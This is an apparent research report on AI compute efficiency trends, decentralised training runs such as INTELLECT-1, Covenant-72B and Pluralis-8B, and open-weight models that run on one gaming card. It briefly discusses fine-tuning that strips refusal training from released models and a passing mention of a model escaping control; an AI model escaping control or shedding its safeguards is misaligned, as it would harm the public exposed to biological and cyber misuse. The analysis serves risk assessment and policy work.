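Pilz and colleagues infer that large developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability. They point out that GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed abilities in mathematics and programming that nobody had seen in a model before. This fits the inference, but it is one example, and Grok 4 is a partial counterexample because its lead over smaller rivals was unremarkable. The inference is more likely to hold for the few largest developers as a group than for the one that spends most.

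A small team seems unlikely to overtake larger developers by finding a much better method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A small team might also not recognise such a method if its benefit shows only in large training runs. Narrow biological models are the main exception.

The first developer to train a model with a dangerous ability may not notice it. If the developer tests carelessly, it may release the model and learn what it can do from users, some of them malicious. If the developer does notice, it has some time before others can train a similar model, which Pilz and colleagues call a critical period. They suggest using this time for defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. This works only if the developer tells the government what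 it found and keeps the model from spreading, and if the defences can be built in time.

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws if the people who find them start at once, but probably too short to pass a law on DNA screening and get every supplier to comply. If the danger is that the model itself escapes control, even a long lead over other developers helps little, because the first developer to train it is already exposed.

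### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

How long the critical period lasts depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, each measuring how well a model predicts text from one of two standard collections. The paper used a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved every eight to nine months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3.

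The figure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the later stages in which developers now teach models to reason and use tools. In 2025, Aaron Scher looked at newer models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several well-known tests. For each level of score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of each line shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The weighted average of the slopes is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×.

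Scher's analysis measures how fast others catch up with an ability that already exists, which is easier than reaching a new one. The followers know that it can be done, often know roughly how, and can train their own models on the stronger model's outputs. Catching up is the right thing to measure when asking who could copy a dangerous model, but it would be slower if developers stopped outsiders from training on their models' outputs.

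As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold fall per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it saves training compute partly by using more compute for each answer.

The method is fragile because each line rests on only a few models. At one score level, the slope is 30,000× a year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. But the gap reflects Grok 4's inefficient use of compute. Scher's own best guess is 20× a year,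 well below the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 200×.

Statistical models also have problems. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times too high. After reviewing the evidence, Ho estimates the rate at about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, but adds that this guess might change from day to day.

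The cost of running models provides a rough cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running different models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell 5–10× a year, or about 3× after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between providers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this nearly agrees with the older estimate for training and with a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that the rates for training and running models are close. This agreement is only weak support for the training estimate, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

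| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and nanochat | 1.5–1.7× | One ability, trained for in 2019 and 2026 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | Scores on many tests, combined into one scale |
| Ho | 10× | Judgement from all the estimates |
| Scher | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 |

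None of these estimates measures a dangerous ability. Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, so scores may improve faster than the models' other abilities.

### Why the rate depends on scale

The compute needed to train GPT-2 fell much more slowly than the other estimates suggest, possibly because GPT-2 is a weak model. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of matching the best-scoring models on a set of hard science questions fell 31× a year, but the price of matching the worst fell only 1.7× a year.

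*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and co-authors, offers an explanation. The team trained small language models, removed modern improvements from them, and measured how much more compute they then needed to reach the same error. The improvements made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, but the saving from the transformer itself was larger at higher performance. It needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to reach a modest level of performance, and a 29th to reach a better one.

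The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting the early scaling laws, which had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. This correction and the transformer together account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total saving between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,400-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP. Hardware improved more than 20-fold in about the same time.

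The large figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Ho points out that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurements at several scales among the evidence researchers still need.

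The finding has other support for runs that are literally small. Gundlach later studied a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, and found that the compute needed fell about 1.6× a year, or 2.2× including better data. But an RTX 5090 running for a year performs about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is not small by this standard. That is a sixth of the run for which the team estimates the 3,400-fold saving, so the card's owner would get much of the benefit.

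The finding is more troublesome for forecasts. If most of the past gain came from two changes whose benefit grew as developers spent more, then the compute needed for a fixed ability fell when those changes arrived, rather than steadily every year. Gundlach and co-authors illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Today's 10^26 FLOP runs already use transformers and a sensible balance of parameters and text, so matching their abilities with less compute will take new inventions or better data.

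### When one gaming card would be enough

Suppose, all the same, that the compute needed for an ability keeps falling by a constant factor each year. The waiting time until a given amount of compute is enough is then:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly factor)

An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today takes about 43,000 times the compute that one RTX 5090 supplies in a year (10^26 ÷ (2.3 × 10^21)). If the compute needed falls 3× a year, the wait until a year on one card is enough is log(43,000) ÷ log(3), or 9.7 years. The card's owner then needs another year to do the training. The last column of the table gives the wait for somebody with as much compute as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

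| Yearly fall in compute needed | One RTX 5090 for a year | The compute of the DeepSeek-V3 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 23 years | 7 years |
| 3× | 9.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 6× | 6.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 10× | 4.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 2.6 years | 10 months |

The assumed yearly factor matters far more than the number of cards. Using ten cards instead of one would shorten the wait by about two years at 3× a year and by seven months at 60×, if the cards worked together perfectly. Better hardware also has a limited effect. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades. If gaming cards followed that trend, a card of the same price would be enough after 7.1 years instead of 9.7 at 3× a year, and after 2.4 years instead of 2.6 at 60×. In 2026, however, gaming card prices rose sharply.

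The 10^26 FLOP is only an example, and the calculation assumes the card's owner has the best methods and data of the day, although the leading developers keep theirs secret. The forecast's biggest leap is to assume a 43,000-fold fall in the compute needed. For GPT-2's ability, the fall was 21- to 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a fall of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but that is an estimate from a statistical model, and nobody has confirmed it by retraining an old model with that much less compute. At 60× a year, the forecast also extends a trend from about two years of data for longer than the trend has lasted.

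Even if compute requirements fall as fast as Scher's analysis suggests, an RTX 5090 may run out of memory before it runs out of compute. It can hold only about 2.4 billion parameters during training. nanochat gets the best results for its compute with about 10.5 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the best use of a year's compute on the card would be to train a model with 6 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as fit in memory. The owner could instead train a smaller model on more text, but it would be less capable than the larger model trained with the same compute.

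Memory requirements also seem to fall more slowly than compute. Between GPT-2 and nanochat, compute fell at least 21-fold, while the number of parameters in the main layers only halved. The saving in memory was even smaller, because nanochat's lookup tables take up memory but use almost no arithmetic. In Scher's comparison of the two Alibaba models, compute fell about tenfold, while parameters fell from 72 billion to 30 billion. Ho and co-authors likewise found that progress came mostly from needing less data and less from needing fewer parameters, though Ho calls the evidence weak.

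The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about 1 TB, according to Barnett, so storing one model takes 31 RTX 5090s and training it takes several times as many. Training a model on a single card would require fitting the same ability into a tiny fraction of that space. This may be possible for a narrow skill, but it looks much harder for an ability that draws on wide knowledge. Adding cards provides more memory but brings back the problem of slow links between them.

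## INTELLECT-1 and later runs: training on machines joined over the internet

One or two gaming cards are too slow and have too little memory to train a leading model, but a great many people own them. Several projects have tried to train one model on scattered machines joined over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a company linking its own large clusters in different places. A company's success at that would not show that small owners can do the same, because the company still has full-sized clusters. Some of the best-known internet projects do not show it either, because they ran on datacentre chips.

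### Why chips exchange data at every step

The simplest way to share the work is to give every machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, the set of examples used for one update. Each machine calculates from its own examples how every parameter should change. The machines then average their results and all make the same change. Without this averaging, each copy would learn only from its own examples and the copies would diverge. Chips in a datacentre update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

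Each exchange contains one number per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 32 bits per number and two transfers of each number, one update would take:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

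Training would need about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding machines doesn't help, because each one still has to send as much. The largest model that this connection could synchronise within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2. The volunteer project CrowdGPT picked roughly this size for its model *Crowd-v1*, which has 658 million parameters. The project released them with random values for volunteers to train.

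### Letting machines work alone

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a 2023 method that makes the exchanges much rarer. One round works like this:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each machine calculates the difference between its old and new parameters.
4. The machines average these differences and use the average, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared parameters.

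With 500 steps per round, the time spent on exchanges falls from 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut that to two and a half years.

The copies drift apart while they train separately, so the same compute produces a somewhat worse model. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a normal cluster, though this is a large extrapolation. The original DiLoCo experiments stopped at 400 million parameters, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended them to 1.1 billion on four servers with eight H100s each.

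DiLoCo also requires every participant to have enough memory to train the whole model, and an RTX 5090 can train only about 2.4 billion parameters. For larger models, each participant has to be a server with several chips, or the method has to change.

### INTELLECT-1: H100 servers on three continents

The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo for the first large run of this kind, described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The company trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. That comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a little less than the European Commission's small model took. Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing power, but all of it came from servers with eight H100s each. Up to 14 servers, or 112 chips, worked at the same time.

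Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then shared its changes with the others as 8-bit numbers. This reduced the traffic 400-fold. The connections between servers carried 500 to 4,000 Mbps, mostly much faster than a home connection.

| Location of the servers | Typical time per exchange | Share of time spent calculating | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | – | 100% | 43% |
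| United States | 103 seconds | 96% | 41% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% | 37% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% | 36% |

Spreading the work over three continents therefore reduced training speed by about a sixth. Training also continued as servers joined and left, but when four of twelve disappeared at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

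INTELLECT-1 was unremarkable for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA models from 2023, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a small Qwen model trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute, which suggests that training over the internet did not make the model much worse.

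### Covenant-72B: more compute, still in datacentre chips

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* what they called the largest run of its kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and a seventh as much as DeepSeek-V3. Anyone could join without permission, and a blockchain scheme rewarded participants whose contributions improved the model. But each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, datacentre chips of the same generation as the B300. Each round used contributions from 17 participants on average and 20 at most.

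The run used SparseLoCo, a version of DiLoCo presented in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each server trains alone for 30 steps, then divides its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The server stores what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. The message is 146 times smaller than one with every number in full, and because the servers send it only every 30 steps, total traffic falls about 4,400-fold.

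Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, on connections limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These figures seem inconsistent, because one contribution is about 2 GB by the description above, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than each server. If so, a server with a fast home connection would have spent about a third of its time waiting.

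The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training text since then could account for part of the result. By contrast, the first run of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet, used 1.2 trillion tokens and scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

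Some later stages of training are easier to split among scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem and then learns from the ones that score well. Writing the answers takes much of the compute, and machines can do it separately, even with parameters that are a few updates old. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters, so it skipped the first stage of training, which takes the most compute. For the larger INTELLECT-3, it went back to training in one place.

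### Pluralis-8B: a run with gaming cards

Volunteers have trained small models on home hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions one group that took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older datacentre chip. The most informative recent case is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026 and describe in *Agora* (2026). It has 8.6 billion parameters, too many for one gaming card to train.

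Pluralis Research got around the memory problem by splitting the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Each machine holds only one stage. It receives intermediate results from a machine holding the previous stage, does its part of the calculation and passes the results on. The backward pass then goes through the same machines in reverse order.

Splitting a model into stages on different machines saves memory but creates more traffic. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the intermediate results sent between one stage and the next come to 671 million bits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Pluralis designed its model so that machines could send the same results exactly using a hundredth as many numbers. Several machines also held copies of the same stage and had to keep them similar. Every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued,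 so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

The run processed 500 billion tokens and took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1. It processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same advertised speed would in the same time. Training continued while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its error in predicting text stayed close to that of a reference run in a datacentre, but the reference run used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't test whether compression made the model worse.

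Of the 330 contributed machines, 55% had a consumer card, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. Another 22% had an L40S, a datacentre card, and the rest had professional workstation cards, so Avraham and colleagues' description of the machines as mostly consumer GPUs is only loosely accurate. Only about 60 contributors could take part at any one time, alongside 44 machines run by Pluralis. The company's machines handled all of the first and last stages, which had 30% of the combined speed. If its machines in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

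About 30 gaming cards were working at a time. Even if all had been RTX 5090s, they would have supplied only about a sixth of the combined speed, which equalled that of 40 H100s. Many of the cards were probably not in homes. A machine needed at least 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbps connection to join, and the median contributor's machine had 504 GB and 703 Mbps, more like a rented server than a gaming PC.

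Gaming cards can help train a model too large for any one of them, but the evidence comes from a few dozen cards with a company's machines at both ends. Adapting a finished model may be easier. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that a compression method for further training over slow connections matched the results of uncompressed training and was more than 40 times as fast.

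### The distance to the frontier

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported or finished | November 2024 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Chips | Datacentre | Datacentre | Gaming, workstation and datacentre |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Fraction of Grok 4's estimated compute | 1/8,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/16,000 |

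In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. It also found that the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used to train the largest models was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen, because it doubts that the projects can gather enough chips.

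The 2026 runs fit the estimated gap but not the estimated growth rate. Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which is more than a year old. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew eightfold in 16 months, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. At 20-fold a year, the record would have reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP by then, about the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change the rate. Still, the 20-fold rate goes back to a time when the runs were tiny, and it is much easier to multiply a tiny run by 20 than one that already uses 160 B200s.

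### How much computing power the world's gaming cards have

If 100 million gaming cards were in use, with an average speed of 40 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers (about a fifth of an RTX 5090's), their combined advertised speed would equal that of 4 million H100s. The number of cards and their average speed are both assumptions, and the total could easily be three times higher or lower. For comparison, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. At 35% utilisation, all the gaming cards together could do the arithmetic needed to train Grok 4 in four days.

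But most of them could not take part, because Pluralis required a card with 24 GB of memory, which only the most expensive gaming cards have. The table assumes that 2% of cards qualify, that these average 150 trillion FLOP/s, and that 1% of their owners join.

| | Cards | Combined speed in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All gaming cards | 100 million | 4 million |
| Cards with at least 24 GB | 2 million | 300,000 |
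| Cards whose owners join | 20,000 | 3,000 |

One per cent would be a huge turnout by the standards of these projects. The Pluralis run received requests to join from only 612 different internet addresses. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about the advertised speed of 2,500 H100s. Its work was also easier to divide among volunteers than training a model, because their computers could run separate simulations without waiting for one another.

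If the 20,000 cards ran day and night for nine months at the Pluralis run's 24% utilisation, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a thirtieth of that used for Grok 4. If joining so many machines also made training six times less efficient, as the extrapolation for DiLoCo suggests, the effective compute would be slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's.

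Even this assumes the model can be split finely enough. In the Pluralis run, each machine held at least one whole layer. DeepSeek-V3's layers average 11 billion parameters. At 13 bytes per parameter, training one layer takes about 143 GB, several times the memory of any gaming card. The volunteers would have to spread each layer's experts over many machines, which adds traffic at every layer. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, nobody has demonstrated one such method, Learning@home, beyond 257 million parameters. A model without experts would be easier to split but would need more arithmetic to reach the same ability.

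Owners also want to use their PCs, and they pay for the power. Running an RTX 5090 all year costs about $500 in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying owners might attract more of them. Start-ups already offer to rent idle gaming PCs to run finished models, but Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls the profitability of this unproven.

Bitcoin is the main example of payment attracting computing power on a huge scale. Epoch AI values the equipment behind it at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. However, Bitcoin mining moved from home computers to specialised machines because these did more work for the same electricity. Paid AI training would probably move from gaming cards to datacentre chips for the same reason.

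## Released models that run on one gaming card

The owner of a gaming card cannot train a leading model, but doesn't need to if a developer has already released one. An open-weight model runs on the user's own hardware, so no company can see the questions or cut off access. The danger depends on how capable a model can fit on one card and how much users can improve it.

### What it takes to run a model

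Running a model takes much less memory than training it. DeepSeek's training run stored about 13 bytes per parameter, most of them used to calculate the next adjustment to the parameters. A finished model needs only the parameters, and users can round each one to 4 bits, or half a byte. This compression, called quantisation, usually makes the model slightly worse.

Epoch AI estimates the memory needed to run a model as the sum of three parts. The compressed parameters take about 0.54 bytes each. A cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. For a text of 8,000 tokens it takes about 7 GB. The software needs another 2 GB or so. For a model with 30 billion parameters, that gives:

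30 billion × 0.54 bytes + 7 GB + 2 GB ≈ 25 GB

An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the 30-billion-parameter model fits. By the same method, Epoch AI estimates that the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 and about 28 billion on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. Long answers lower these limits. At 20,000 tokens, the average length for some reasoning models, the cache grows to about 16 GB, and the model no longer fits on an RTX 5090 unless the user compresses the cache too. Training the model at 13 bytes per parameter would take 390 GB, or 13 RTX 5090s.

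The difference in arithmetic is far larger. The table assumes a model that uses all 30 billion parameters for every token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3.

| Task | Arithmetic (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 1,200 years, if it fitted in memory |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | about 7 hours |
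| Writing an answer of 10,000 tokens | 6 × 10^14 | about 1.5 minutes |

Memory speed determines the last figure. To write one token, the card has to read all 16 GB of parameters, which takes about 9 milliseconds, so it can write at most about 110 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, which Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes to severe software bottlenecks.

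A user can also run a model that is much too large for the card by keeping most of it in the PC's ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up nearly 400 GB, so the PC needed many times the memory of a normal gaming PC. The approach tends to be slow and is practical only because the model is a mixture of experts.

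### How far gaming-card models trail the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through the top scores of each group and measured how many months apart the lines were.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
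| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag was indeed longest in users' votes, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions.

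Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500, but by November 2026 the card alone cost at least $6,599. The higher price probably stops few people from running models of this size, since the card is cheap to rent and compressed versions also run on a good laptop.

Small models have kept improving since then. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched the low and medium effort settings of GPT-5, then eight months old, on the company's index. They did not match GPT-5 at its best.

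Alibaba released a stronger model, Qwen3.8 27B, in August. It scored one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. These results put Qwen3.8 27B five to six months behind the best closed models at its release, or slightly more given the one-point gap.

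But the small model did much worse on newer tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder version, 60% of which relies on private questions or withheld answers that developers cannot easily train for. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while the best model whose weights were already public scored 32. The gaming-card model scored 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The old and new scores are not on the same scale, but the small model had almost caught up with much larger open-weight models in August and was clearly behind the best of them on the new index. Some of those larger models were newer, which explains part of the difference.

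*how far behind are open models* (2026) finds a similar pattern for open-weight models of all sizes. For each score level on 17 tests, it measures the time between the first closed model reaching that level and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Some of the difference may be an artefact. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty software can make the models perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one "private" mathematics test, which could have raised its scores.

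| Comparison | Open-weight models included | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | 6–12 months |
| Willison and yaroslavvb combined, August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | 5–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Any size | 4 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Any size | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 months (private tests) |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Any size | 3 months |

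A lag of six to twelve months therefore still seems a fair estimate for gaming-card models in late 2026, with the lower end applying to familiar tests. The lag also grows between releases. Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Qwen3.8 27B had been out for more than three months by then. Its likely successor on gaming cards, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI system.

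Small models are particularly weak at remembering facts. On a test that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 at medium effort scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes this to size, because more parameters can store more facts, and longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing ones. A small model with web search can look up much of what it lacks, but it would still be at a disadvantage in work that needs a lot of specialist knowledge, such as biology.

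### Finding software flaws

The lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity is for the best open-weight models. Most of those are far too large for a gaming card, so the lag for small models is probably longer. Open-weight models also lag in programming. On a private test in which a model has to make changes that a software project would accept, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 46% of tasks and the best open-weight model in 28%.

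Small models can appear to match the best ones at finding flaws if a tester picks out the faulty piece of code and asks what is wrong with it, because the tester has already done most of the search. A real attacker has to find those few lines among perhaps millions, dismiss many false alarms and show that the flaw is usable. A model that reports a flaw in every piece of code would pass this kind of test but be useless in practice. A fair comparison gives both models the whole program and counts their false alarms.

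A small model is cheap enough to run over the same code many times, and an attacker needs only one success. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index in September with partners including IBM and Nvidia. It combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix flaws, which is closer to real work than explaining a flaw that someone else has found. But the index measures defence, so a good score doesn't show that a model could carry out an attack.

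### What fine-tuning adds

A user who is not satisfied with a released model can train it further. Updating all 30 billion parameters would again take about 390 GB. A common shortcut is to leave the compressed model unchanged and train a small number of extra parameters, perhaps 1% as many. These need only about 4 GB, so the job can fit on one card.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills and undo the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research into why safeguards collapse after fine-tuning and how to make them last. A developer can add filters to a closed model or ban a customer, but it can do neither once it has released the weights. Testing a model as released is therefore a poor way to learn what a determined user could turn it into.

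OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, before it released them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with web access on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the fine-tuned models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models.

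The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, but would not increase it substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. An internal advisory group agreed that the larger model had not reached "High" even after this training, and OpenAI released both models.

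This is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, because few attackers could have trained it better than OpenAI. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the weights will still be public in later years, when attackers will have better methods. The comparison with other open-weight models is also a weak safeguard if every developer relies on it. Each new model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the total increase after ten releases may be large.

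The result is also weak evidence about current models. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and o3 scores 147. A hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which came out in February 2026 and is small enough for an RTX 5090, scores 145. The margins of error overlap, and general ability differs from skill with pathogens. Still, a model that fits on one gaming card now seems at least as capable as the one OpenAI tested, and not far below o3. Researchers would need new tests to find out whether fine-tuning could make such a model dangerous.

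### Distillation

Small models improve quickly partly because of distillation. A developer sends many questions to a teacher model, collects its answers, often with its reasoning, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes a small student model to produce similar answers. The student learns from worked solutions that the teacher may have needed a lot of compute to learn to write.

In scores collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B got 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model R1, which scored 62%. Another descendant, s1-32B, from a team led by Stanford University, scored 60% after training on only 1,000 examples. If each example had 10,000 tokens, the full set would have 10 million, which one RTX 5090 can process in about seven hours. Both later models started from Qwen2.5-32B, though, so Alibaba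 had already done the expensive part of the training.

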